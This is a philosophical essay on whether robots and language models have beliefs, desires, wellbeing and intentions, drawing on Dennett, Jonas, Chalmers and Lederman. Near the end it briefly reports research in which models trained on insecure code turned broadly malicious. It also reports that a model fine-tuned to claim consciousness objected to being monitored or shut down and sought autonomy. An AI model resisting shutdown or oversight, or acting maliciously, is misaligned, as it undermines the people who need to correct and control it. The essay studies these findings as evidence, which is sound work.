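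Woodward, who is also in this camp, thinks that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. If he is right, giving the robot cameras, hands and a better model of its opponents would bring it no closer to aboutness, since each only adds more causes and effects. But his claim is the point in dispute. Dretske's rat learned about the light through causes and effects alone, and what it learned seems to be at least the beginning of aboutness.

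The phenomenal view also has trouble with beliefs that the believer isn't currently thinking about. A sleeping woman has thousands of beliefs, though she may be experiencing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* entry reports that relatively few philosophers hold the strongest version of the theory, on which all intentionality is phenomenal. The entry notes that there may be too few conscious states to account for all intentional states.

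Galen Strawson accepts the consequence. He compares a sleeper's brain to a CD in its box, which contains no music although a machine could use it to produce some. Uriah Kriegel instead says that an unconscious state is about milk if an ideal interpreter would read it that way, and that the reading gets its meaning from the interpreter's own conscious thoughts. This view is surprisingly close to Dennett's. It also implies that a sleeping woman's wish for her son to recover has its content only because of somebody else's experience, or somebody's possible experience, which is hard to accept. An interpreter could presumably give content to the poker robot's states in the same way, and the content of the robot's desires would then depend on an interpreter no more than a sleeping person's does.

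### Does purpose need a life to lose?

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, was objecting to *cybernetics*, the study of self-regulation in machines and organisms. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed an account of purpose based on *negative feedback*, in which a system corrects its behavior using the gap between its present state and its goal. A homing torpedo has a purpose in this sense, because it turns whenever the sound of the ship shifts to one side.

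In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas replied that the torpedo carries out a purpose but does not have one. It has a sensor connected to a rudder. A fox chasing a hare likewise has senses and muscles, but it also has an interest in catching the hare, because it must eat. Jonas traced this interest to metabolism. An organism must constantly replace its material to keep its form, and it dies if it stops, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off. A moving animal must also cross a distance and wait before it can satisfy a need, and Jonas held that appetite and fear arise in that interval.

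On this view, the poker robot has nothing at stake in the game. Losing every chip doesn't change it, whereas a person who loses her rent money is worse off. The desire to win would belong to the robot's owner, just as the desire to sink a ship belongs to the navy and not to the torpedo.

According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas based the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the careful description of experience. He did not think that science could establish that organisms have purposes. We know what it is to need something because we are living bodies, and we recognise the same thing in a fox. This makes his criterion hard to apply to anything very unlike us. People also see effort in the movements of a toy robot, and they cannot work out when this is a mistake by describing their own experience.

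Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, try to connect Jonas to biology through the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which defines a living thing by how it keeps making itself. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds the reacting chemicals together. Kant had argued that we must think of organisms as if they had purposes but cannot know that they do. Weber and Varela believe we can now treat those purposes as real.

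Thompson developed the same idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). He pointed out that sugar is food only for something that needs it to stay alive, such as a bacterium. The bacterium's metabolism therefore gives the sugar a significance that nobody assigned to it. Thompson thought it unlikely that a bacterium has any experience, so his requirement is weaker than Searle's. A thing must be alive to have purposes, but it doesn't have to feel anything.

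The contrast between organisms and machines is less sharp than Jonas supposed. Some bacteria form spores that nearly stop metabolizing and revive years later when conditions improve. Engineers could also build a machine that cannot safely stop. If the robot guarding Dennett's sleeper permanently lost its memory whenever its power failed, it would have to keep finding fuel to remain the robot it was. Thompson could answer that the robot still does not produce its own parts. But it is unclear why wanting should depend on that, since a woman with an artificial heart valve wants to live as much as anyone, even though her body did not produce the valve.

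That reply works for the sleeper's robot but not for the poker robot, which is predictable but has nothing to lose. If Jonas and Thompson are right that a purpose needs something at stake, then predictability is not enough for belief and desire, even in systems that play brilliantly.

### Can anything matter to a robot?

Haugeland, who wrote the encyclopedia article on intentionality with Dennett, said in a 1979 essay on language that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that understanding a story takes more than facts and grammar, because the reader must grasp what matters to the people in it. Suppose a poker player loses her last chips, an opponent says, "Lovely hand," and the table falls silent. To understand the silence, a reader has to know what it is to be humiliated. A computer that has never cared how it looks to others could at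 most learn which remarks people make next.

Someone who applies this objection to the poker robot can accept the mathematics of its bluffing but denies that it understands what winning and losing are. The method that trained Libratus kept running totals of "regret", but nobody thinks the program felt regret about its bets.

Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, notes that Haugeland's claim covered traditional programs, which manipulate symbols by rules, but not robots. Dennett asks whether something could matter to Cog, a humanoid robot he was helping a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build. Cog's eyes were cameras mounted so delicately that it could ruin them by punching itself in the face, so the team planned to give it a simple alarm system, like a baby's protective reflexes. Cog would also have sensitive skin over the motors that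 stuck out at its elbows, and it was supposed to learn quickly not to bump them.

This skin would send the same sort of signal for a gentle touch and a damaging blow, with no label marking the second as pain. Whether a signal worked as an alarm would depend on how the rest of the system used it. The team also wanted Cog to like company. It would prefer to keep certain people's faces in view and would work to stop these "mothers" from turning away. Dennett says that anyone who dislikes such words may speak of "preference-functions" instead.

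Dennett concludes that Cog would feel something like pleasure when it got what it preferred and displeasure when something blocked it. These would be crude, "cartoon" feelings, but he says the same may be true of the feelings of clams and houseflies. If anyone calls them mere imitations, he asks on what grounds. He thinks our reasons for saying that things matter to Cog would parallel our reasons for saying so of one another, which would shift most or all of the burden of proof to the sceptic.

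This is a good answer to Haugeland, who asked for caring but did not insist on any special inner feeling. A robot that protects itself, seeks out people and changes its behaviour after being hurt has much of what we look for in a caring animal. It is a weaker answer to Searle. The same signal can serve as a caress or an alarm, which shows that its *function* depends on the whole system. Searle could agree and still deny that either would feel like anything to Cog. Two years later, in *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett said that scientific method puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a creature has a mind. He thought that even the keenest defenders of animal consciousness accepted this burden. It is not obvious why claims about robots should face a lower standard.

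### Bacteria that seek their own good

Dennett also gives a more general answer in *Intentional Systems Theory*. He says the intentional stance works whether or not the supposed agent really appreciates its goals. He counts this as a strength because it helps explain how real goal-seeking could have begun among things that appreciated nothing.

A swimming bacterium shows what he means. The gut bacterium *E. coli* cannot steer towards food. It swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. As it swims it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with what it was a few seconds earlier, and it puts off the next tumble if things are getting better. Suppose that it swims 20 micrometres a second, for two seconds when it happens to be heading towards the food and for one second when it is heading away. If it sets off each way equally often, then two runs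 take three seconds and bring it

(2 × 20) − (1 × 20) = 20 micrometres

closer on average. Someone who knows only that it "wants" sugar can predict where a crowd of these bacteria will gather. And the sugar is good for the bacterium itself, not for an owner, so this is a better example of a thing's own goal than the torpedo is.

The bacterium can also go wrong. The biologist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. It still does not seem to appreciate anything. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett goes back further, to self-copying molecules that existed before cells. He says there were reasons for what these molecules did, but they did not know them. He quotes the biologist Manfred Eigen's description of a virus whose enzyme "sees" a password on the virus's genetic material and copies that material, while ignoring the far more plentiful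 material of the infected cell. Dennett admits that this activity is "vaguely repellent" because it is so purposeful although no conscious subject is behind it.

Human beings descend from mindless molecules and consist of cells that are each about as mindless as a virus. Dennett argues that, unless we contain some secret ingredient, mindless agents must be able to add up to a conscious person. This argument rebuts the claim that nothing made of unfeeling parts could feel, but it doesn't establish which arrangements of those parts do feel, since poker robots and bridges are made of unfeeling parts too.

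Dennett's tolerance helps with the origin of goal-seeking, because a biologist can trace the steps from molecules to bacteria to worms without deciding at which step "seeking" becomes literal. But this works only because she leaves open whether any of them appreciates its goals, so her account cannot by itself explain how a creature came to feel thirsty. Dennett has a separate theory for that, since he thinks consciousness is an advanced product of minds and not their foundation, but someone who shares Searle's view will not agree that wanting can come before feeling.

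*Kinds of Minds* is also in tension with the sufficiency claim. Dennett calls all these things intentional systems, from molecules upwards, yet he calls thermostats "pseudoagents" and says that our single-celled ancestors "still didn't have minds". If being an intentional system is all it takes to have beliefs and desires, then these ancestors had beliefs and desires but no minds. That could be so if a mind needs many beliefs, or beliefs that work together in the right way. But it would be simpler to say that the ancestors only behaved somewhat *like* believers, as his vocabulary suggests.

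In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett gives more importance to the difference between living parts and manufactured ones. Nerve cells descend from free-living cells that had to look after themselves, and he suggests that they still compete with one another for energy and for a useful role. The chips in a computer get power whatever they do, and they carry out whatever instruction comes next. A brain may therefore organise itself from the bottom up as its cells compete, which no ordinary computer does.

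Dennett concedes less to Jonas here than he seems to. He is explaining why brains and present computers work so differently, and he does not conclude that a machine could never copy the rivalry. Self-interested parts would not be enough for felt wanting either. A yeast cell also looks after itself, and Dennett had observed in 1996 that nerve cells and yeast cells are the same sort of biological thing. If the difference between neurons and chips does turn out to matter for real desire, then predictability is not enough, because we can predict a chess computer's moves without knowing whether its parts compete.

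### Can there be desire without feeling?

Many philosophers with no interest in defending Dennett also think desire does not require consciousness. On the most popular account, a person desires something if she is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Timothy Schroeder's explanation that, on this theory, a desire depends on structures that motivate action, and it can operate outside consciousness. Schroeder calls the theory standard but rejects it, because he thinks motivation is not what makes something a desire.

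Ordinary cases support the view that a desire need not be felt to be real. A man might agree to buy milk on his way home, drive off thinking about an argument with his sister, and find himself turning into the supermarket car park. His desire to buy milk guided his driving even though he was not thinking about milk. People also discover desires they did not know they had. A woman may realise, after turning down a third job abroad, that she has wanted to stay near her parents all along. It would be strange to say that the desire started only when she noticed it, since it explains why she turned down the first two jobs.

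Those who tie desire to consciousness can explain both cases. The man could have thought about the milk if asked, and the woman eventually became aware of what she wanted, so Searle's principle allows both desires. Strawson could say that the driver had a brain state ready to produce a conscious wish for milk, and that we call this state a desire by courtesy. But both explanations make consciousness irrelevant to what the desire did on the road, because the brain state would have turned the steering wheel just the same even if the driver could never have become aware of it.

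On the *hedonic* theory, by contrast, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a machine that cannot feel pleasure cannot want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act from duty, as Kant described, and get no pleasure from it. A son who visits his unpleasant father every Sunday may want to do right by him but get no enjoyment from having done so. One might reply that the son would feel guilty if he stayed at home, so his desire is still connected with feeling. This reply keeps the connection but weakens it, because the son is now acting to avoid a displeasure he may never feel.

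Strawson's imaginary case of the "Weather Watchers" points the other way. These creatures are rooted to the ground, cannot move or act, and are not even disposed to try. They feel and think, and they care deeply about the weather. It seems they can want it to rain. If so, wanting is not just a disposition to act, and Dennett is wrong that being an intentional system is *all there is* to having desires, because the Weather Watchers have no behaviour to predict. But the case does not count against the sufficiency claim, because everything that behaves in the right way might have desires even if some creatures have them without behaving.

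The important case for that claim is a creature that acts on its goals but has never felt anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could know that its members had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. That seems to match what most people would say after negotiating with such aliens for a week, but some might take it back if they learned that the aliens felt nothing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief fits this hesitation. He counts dispositions to act, to think and to have experiences as parts of believing, so a creature that has only some of them is a borderline believer.

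The motivational account seems to explain particular desires better, because it fits the effects they have when the person isn't attending to them. But the driver and the woman with the job offers are both conscious, so their cases do not show that something with no experience at all could want milk or a home. Neither side has an argument on that question that the other must accept.

### When does a desire matter morally?

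Dennett never thought that being an intentional system was enough to make something a person. In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), he lists six conditions that philosophers have proposed:

1. A person is rational.
2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and similar states to a person.
3. Others take a certain attitude, or stance, towards a person.
4. A person can take that attitude towards others in return.
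5. A person can communicate in words.
6. A person is conscious in a special way, which involves self-consciousness.

Dennett thinks the first three conditions all amount to being an intentional system. The fourth requires second-order states, such as beliefs about what others believe. A poker robot that reasons about its opponent's beliefs may partly meet this condition. He ties the fifth to the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, on which a speaker wants her listener to recognise what she is trying to communicate. The sixth includes being able to reflect on one's own desires and wish they were different. Dennett adds that meeting all six might not be enough, because "person" expresses an ideal that people only approach, and any threshold would be arbitrary.

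Babies and dogs are not persons by this standard, but it is still wrong to torment them, so moral standing must require less than personhood. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett connects moral standing with having a mind, since only something with a mind can care what happens to it. He says that denying that a creature has a mind when it does would be "a terrible sin". He first calls attributing a mind to something that lacks one silly at worst, but then corrects himself, because people who thought that bacteria had minds might sacrifice their friends' interests to protect them.

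Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a thing could have wellbeing without being conscious. A being has *wellbeing*, in their sense, if its life can go better or worse for it in a way that others ought to take into account. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants. If a being can have desires without being conscious, it seems it can have wellbeing without being conscious too. They apply this argument to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. In one simulated town, an agent whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited all the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. On this theory, if the agent really wanted a party, getting one made it better off.

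They claim only that several respectable theories together imply that such programs have wellbeing, and do not claim to have proved it. Whether the programs have desires is a separate question, and even if they do, it may not follow that they matter morally.

Philosophers in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham make moral standing depend on *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a thing without this capacity has no interests. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does not harm the stone, because nothing he does can affect its welfare. On this view, an unfeeling agent whose party fails has missed its goal but suffered no misfortune.

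Defenders of the desire theory can reply that people care about more than their experiences. A man whose friends secretly despise him does not have the friendship he wanted, even if he never finds out and enjoys every evening with them. Most people would say that his life is going worse than he thinks. So a frustrated desire can matter even if the frustration is never felt. But the man's friendships are part of a life that he experiences, so the example does not show that a frustrated desire would matter in something that had no experience at all.

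Thermostats make the difficulty worse for anyone who combines the desire theory with Dennett's. If a thermostat wants the room to be warmer, disconnecting the boiler frustrates that desire and, on this combination of views, makes the thermostat's life go slightly worse. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that growing can be good for a plant without giving it wellbeing, because wellbeing depends on a mental life. They therefore need some way to distinguish a desire that is part of a mental life from the mere pursuit of a goal, and Dennett deliberately doesn't draw that distinction. Requiring sentience would make the distinction clear, although which things are sentient is a separate question.

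Dennett gives suffering more moral weight than clever reasoning, but he denies that suffering is just a quantity of pain. When someone treads on your toe, the pain is intense and fully conscious, but it ends so quickly that it hardly matters. He imagines a drug that would gather up a whole year's pain and deliver it in five minutes. If suffering were intensity multiplied by time, those five minutes would have to be about 105,000 times as intense as the year's average. Dennett would gladly take the drug, even if it doubled or quadrupled the total, provided that it did no lasting damage. By that formula, someone who gave everybody the drug at the double rate would double the world's suffering, yet people would be grateful.

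He concludes that the example makes no real sense, because suffering depends on how pain and loss fit into a life. Losing a leg is awful partly because of what one can no longer do and had planned to do. There must also be a lasting subject to whom these things matter. He therefore tells us to study creatures' lives and not only their brains, and he is confident that we will recognise suffering when we find it. His account is plausible for grief and ruined plans, but less so for a burn that lasts an hour. An animal with no plans might suffer a good deal from such a burn, and it has less protection under his account than under Singer's.

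### Does moral status come before belief?

In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) argues that a machine cannot have real beliefs unless it is already something we ought to care about. Most people assume instead that we must find out whether a machine has real beliefs before we can ask what we owe it.

His argument starts with Robby, a robot in 2050 that meets every functional test for having beliefs but is not conscious. John, who supports 25 relatives, has spent the family fortune on sending Robby to a distant planet to mine a medicine, C1. When the price of C1 collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where conditions distort his sensors. By luck, Robby now reports four kilograms of C1 less than a metre down exactly when there are 40 pounds of a valuable solvent, C2, at least 50 feet down. John buys a cheap translation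 device and fits it between Robby's language centre and his voice, so that everyone hears correct reports about C2. A second device translates whatever Robby hears back into talk of C1.

Whether Robby now wants to mine the solvent or the medicine depends on whether the two devices are parts of him or attachments. If they are parts, he talks about C2 and successfully finds it, but if they are attachments, he still hopes to supply the world with medicine. Anderson thinks a purely functional theory has no principled way to decide which parts belong to Robby, and he calls this the *composition problem*.

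He then replaces the robot with a neighbour, Sally. Someone kidnaps her, takes her to an alien planet and secretly puts two such devices in her brain. She believes she is at home growing flowers, which she loves, but she is mining C2. Nobody would say that the devices have given her a new and genuine love of mining. If she learned the truth after 50 years, she would rightly say that her kidnapper had wronged her, and by "plants" she would mean plants. Anderson thinks we can say what she means because it matters to her, and that it matters to her because she is conscious.

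Dennett would probably accept the uncertainty about Robby, as he did about the vending machine that moved to Panama. He could also say more about Sally than Anderson allows. Her fury on discovering the truth is behaviour that we can predict only by ascribing a love of flowers to her. An interpreter who considers everything she would do, not just the translation device's current output, has good reason to treat the device as a trick. The same method might work for Robby. If John removed the devices and told him about the solvent, a sufficiently complex Robby might protest that he had been trying to cure people. We then don't seem to need consciousness to settle what either of them wants.

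Whether Robby feels anything may still matter to what John owes him. Anderson ends by granting his opponents, for the sake of argument, that Robby has real desires, but supposes that he has no feelings. If John leaves the devices out, his family will be homeless. If he fits them, he will frustrate Robby's desires without causing any felt suffering. Anderson thinks almost nobody would give Robby's side much weight, so real desires without feeling would be a "hollow victory" for the robot. John knows that Robby feels nothing only because Anderson stipulates it. The owner of an actual robot like Robby could predict what it would do perfectly well from the intentional stance and still not know whether it felt anything.

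## Do language models count as intentional systems?

Anyone who uses a chatbot is in much the same position as Robby's owner. If a woman pastes in her household budget and says the total is wrong, she can expect the chatbot to look for the mistake, because she takes it to want to help her and to believe there is a mistake. She can make similar predictions when she asks about a letter to her landlord or a cake without eggs. Block's table of conversations would allow equally varied predictions. Dennett could reply that nobody could build the table, but he can't give that reply about chatbots, because they already exist.

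The language model behind the chatbot does not work like the table, either. Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, consists of about 70 billion numbers, a tiny fraction of what Block's tree would need. The model must compute its replies far more efficiently, so it passes Dennett's efficiency test.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

To apply Dennett's definition to a chatbot, we first have to decide what we are predicting. A chess computer is a single machine playing a single game, but a company that offers a chatbot trains one model, runs copies of it on many machines, and uses each machine for many conversations at once. We could be predicting the model, one of its copies, or a single conversation. Anyone who agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that desires could give a program wellbeing also needs to know which of these has the desires.

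David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates he considers and the difficulties with each.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the mathematical function that training produces | it does nothing until somebody runs it, never changes during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts |
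| Physical instance | particular hardware running the model | several data centres may handle one conversation, and one chip may handle many |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | the service may switch to another model partway through |
| Thread | a series of instances, each taking over the conversation's history from the last | it may be spread over many machines and several models |

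Chalmers prefers the thread because it lasts as long as the conversation does. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, repeats his comparison of the thread to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which also depends on hardware in many places. The post concludes that virtual things like the cart are as real as everyday ones. They differ from a fictional character such as Frodo, who cannot respond to a reader.

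The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting companion is an illusion. One reply may come from Vancouver and the next from Virginia, and he says that only the written record connects them. Beckmann and Butlin answer that he overlooks what happens inside the model. As it processes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it stores numbers that later steps can consult. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens and is working on the next, it can draw on

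8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier positions, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. These connections are certainly richer than a transcript. But if the conversation moves to a new machine with the same model, that machine can work out the same numbers from the transcript, so it is not clear that Birch has left out anything that the transcript and the model do not already supply.

Dennett's theory lets us choose instead the grouping that helps us predict the most. If a user says her name is Ruth, attributing the belief that the user is called Ruth helps us predict the replies in the rest of that conversation, but not in the millions of others. Attributing the belief that Paris is in France helps in nearly all of them. So the conversation seems to be the right unit for some beliefs, even though one model produces all the conversations. Similarly, one controller might play each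 of Peacocke's remote-controlled bodies as a separate character.

Keeling and Street (2026) take this approach in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* and conclude that the believer is the *character* that appears in the conversation. They compare it with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. We could predict much of the game from the Queen's desire for order at court, but we could predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to play the Queen properly, and this explanation still works when the players break off to argue about the rules. The game therefore involves only Roberta's and Callum's minds, with no separate minds for their characters.

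Keeling and Street don't think the model is related to its character as Roberta is to the Queen. They cite evidence that models used outside a conversation may produce strings of formatted data that make no psychological sense. If the model has no psychology of its own, the simplest way to explain the conversation is to ascribe beliefs to the character.

Keeling and Street also deny that the character exists only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If a second castaway joined Chuck and each had to predict Wilson's behaviour from Wilson's supposed beliefs, they would have no reason to agree. But two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out. Whether such disagreements can be settled is a good test of whether there is a pattern to discover, and chatbots pass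 it. Keeling and Street do not try to show that interpretationism is true, so they leave open whether the pattern is enough for belief.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers avoids that question by introducing a new word. On his *quasi-interpretivism*, a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires the same way. A chatbot that works through a puzzle with someone and recommends an answer quasi-believes that the answer is right and quasi-desires to help. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025), Chalmers says that an interpretationist would define belief in exactly this way, but he offers the definition only as a stipulation about quasi-belief.

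Chalmers therefore keeps Dennett's definition but drops the sufficiency claim. This brings him close to Dennett's position in 1971, which let doubters speak of "belief-analogues". The convention is useful because a programmer may need to know whether a model takes itself to be writing for Windows or Linux, which affects the commands it will use, and she can find this out without a theory of mind.

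Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has some. Congdon objects that one could equally credit ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, with a quasi-desire to learn more about its user, although talking to ELIZA is nothing like talking to a current model. Chalmers could answer by adopting more of Dennett's definition, which requires voluminous prediction. A short list of rules predicts the behaviour of ELIZA or a thermostat at least as well as attributing a desire would, but nobody has such a list for a modern chatbot.

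That would make quasi-belief more demanding without showing that any quasi-belief is a belief. Chalmers reports that most philosophers don't think being interpretable in the right way is enough for belief. Some interpretationists are less cautious. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, a co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman calls their shared view "objective interpretationism" and rejects the suggestion that such states are not really mental.

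### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman has also argued, with the linguist Kyle Mahowald, that language models provide evidence of real intentions when they invent names. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) starts from the opposite view, which it calls *bibliotechnism*. On this view, a model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and only passes on what people have written. A model's words have only derived meaning, just as a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did.

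Bibliotechnism can account for at least some new sentences. A simple program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name with another from its files, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody had thought it before, but it has a meaning because people supplied the words and the structure of the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that much of what a language model writes gets its meaning in a similar way. The model produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

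New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If no one had used it for him before, the model cannot have inherited the reference from its training text.

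A bibliotechnist might find the necessary human intentions somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rated answers during training.** A model without this training could probably still do the task.
- **The model's builders.** One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's words meant anything.
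- **The user.** A random process might have generated the prompt.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising suggestion, but a reader could make equally good sense of letters that the wind had blown into the sand, which mean nothing.

They think it is simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention to the model explains the text and predicts how the model would answer more questions about her. If interpretationism is true, that success is evidence that the model really has the intention.

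Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have intentions. They do not claim to have shown that interpretationism is true. Suppose someone gives it a 30 per cent chance and thinks that, if it is true, the example raises the probability that models have intentions from 50 to 80 per cent. If the example makes no difference on any other theory, her overall confidence rises by 0.3 × 0.3, a modest but worthwhile nine percentage points.

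The finished description may fit Robespierre even if nothing in the model specified him when it began. To check this, we could restart the conversation many times from just after the invented name first appears and see whom each continuation describes. If some described Robespierre and others Marie Antoinette, it would be hard to say that the model had intended the name for him all along.

### Is usefulness only evidence?

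List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a weaker connection between prediction and belief than interpretationists do. He treats the success of the intentional stance as *evidence* that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The licence does not give the person that ability, and someone might have either without the other. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains what they observe, but gravity is not the same thing as its usefulness in explanations.

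List's proposal can handle Block's machine. If predictability is only evidence of beliefs, the machine is a case where that evidence would be misleading. But because List no longer claims that predictability is sufficient for belief and desire, he needs to say what they are. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. So on his view, whether a language model has beliefs and desires depends on what goes on inside it.

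Researchers have found some internal states of the right kind in language models. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models the names of places, historical figures and news headlines. They found internal representations of location and date that held up across different prompts, and individual units that reliably encoded one or the other. List also quotes Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help people plan a journey. Training a model to continue text could therefore give it beliefs, even though nobody intended it to.

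An atlas represents where Paris is but has no beliefs, so a language model's representation of where Paris is need not be a belief either. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a representation in a model to count as a belief. It should be accurate where we would expect the system to get things right, cohere with the system's other representations, work in the same way across different subjects, and be used by the system in deciding what to do. The atlas fails the last condition because it doesn't decide anything. Testing a model against that condition requires studying its behaviour, because we can tell whether the model uses a representation only by finding out what difference the representation makes to its output.

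List uses a test of whether a mental state makes the difference to an action to decide whether an agent controls its actions. The state makes the difference if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have done so with it in similar circumstances. Researchers can do something like removing one intention from a language model while leaving everything else alone, because they can change the model's internal numbers while it runs. A surgeon usually can't do this to a person.

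### Are the necessary intentions missing?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warned that people would ascribe beliefs to language models too easily. He argued that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more likely we are to think them more human than they are, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse. He advised people to keep reminding themselves of how the systems work.

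Many readers took Shanahan to be saying that a language model is nothing but a predictor of words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that this depends on which system we mean. A bare model is a mathematical description of how words are distributed in human language, and it does nothing by itself. He thinks belief is bound up with behaviour, so he does not regard the bare model as a believer. A chatbot built on the model does behave, which brings it closer to "the natural home" of the word "belief". We still need to qualify the word, but less so as engineers add more to the system.

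This resembles Dennett's point about adding eyes, ears and a fuel budget to a thermostat. The main disagreement is about where ordinary chatbots belong in that series. Shanahan warns against ascribing beliefs to a system because it *sounds* human. That warning is compatible with careful use of the intentional stance, since Dennett requires that the ascriptions predict what the system will do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention. Language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, they argue, so what the models write is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the reply that a model could borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers.

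Lederman and Mahowald also hold that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with original meaning. But they reason in the other direction, from the apparent meaning of "Marion Starlight" to an intention behind it. We can't choose between these arguments by appealing to the connection between meaning and intention, because the choice depends on whether models have intentions. Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim will say that a sufficiently predictable model has them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with how people use chatbots. A traveller who asks a chatbot to translate a street sign can learn from the translation not to park there, even if its words have only borrowed meaning, like the words on a photocopy.

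### One set of beliefs or many?

Both sides need to know how well beliefs and desires predict a language model's behaviour. Congdon thinks most of them are too fragile to be much use. He says a model's quasi-beliefs "invert instantly" if a user tells it to play a villain, and a user can also order it to stop chatting and output only computer code. He grants that some preferences persist, such as the concern for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models. But if we needed a new set of beliefs and desires for every prompt, we would be fitting them to the behaviour afterwards, as Dennett did with the lectern.

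A made-up case shows how much depends on the number of characters. Suppose a model is a helpful assistant in half of its conversations and a villain in the other half. The assistant refuses dangerous requests 95 per cent of the time, and the villain 5 per cent. Someone who ascribes a single set of desires to the model can expect refusals half the time, which is no better than guessing. Someone who knows which character she is dealing with saves

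1 − [0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05)] ≈ 0.71 bits

on each request. It takes one bit to say which of the two characters is present, so she is ahead by the second request. With a thousand equally likely characters, it would take about ten bits, and she would need about 14 requests to recover the cost. The intentional stance is therefore most useful if a model has few characters and each lasts for some time.

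Beckmann and Butlin describe relevant experiments from 2026, in which Lu and colleagues told three openly available models to play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and answer questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. A model's internal activity can vary in thousands of independent directions, but just four accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the direction that accounted for the most variation had roles like teacher and librarian at one end and ghosts and demons at the other.

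This shows that the roles differ in a fairly simple way, but not that there are only a few characters. A map has only two dimensions and still has room for any number of towns. Beckmann and Butlin therefore also need evidence that models tend to settle into certain characters and stay there. They find some for three:

- **The helpful assistant.** Companies train models to be this character, and it usually takes pressure from the user to dislodge it.
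- **An "evil" character.** Researchers who trained models on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, found that the models became malicious on unrelated subjects. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports produced very similar internal changes. Once a conversation has brought this character out, it is hard to steer the model back.
- **"Aura".** This is Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious being that many users write to tell him they have discovered in a chatbot.

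Aura provides the best evidence that we can learn something new by taking the intentional stance. Chua and colleagues trained a model on just 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The trained model also objected to being monitored or shut down, and said it wanted autonomy. We might expect this of something that believes it is conscious and so has something to lose. Ascribing this one belief helps us predict a range of answers, though the model may simply have learned from stories about conscious machines that they say these things.

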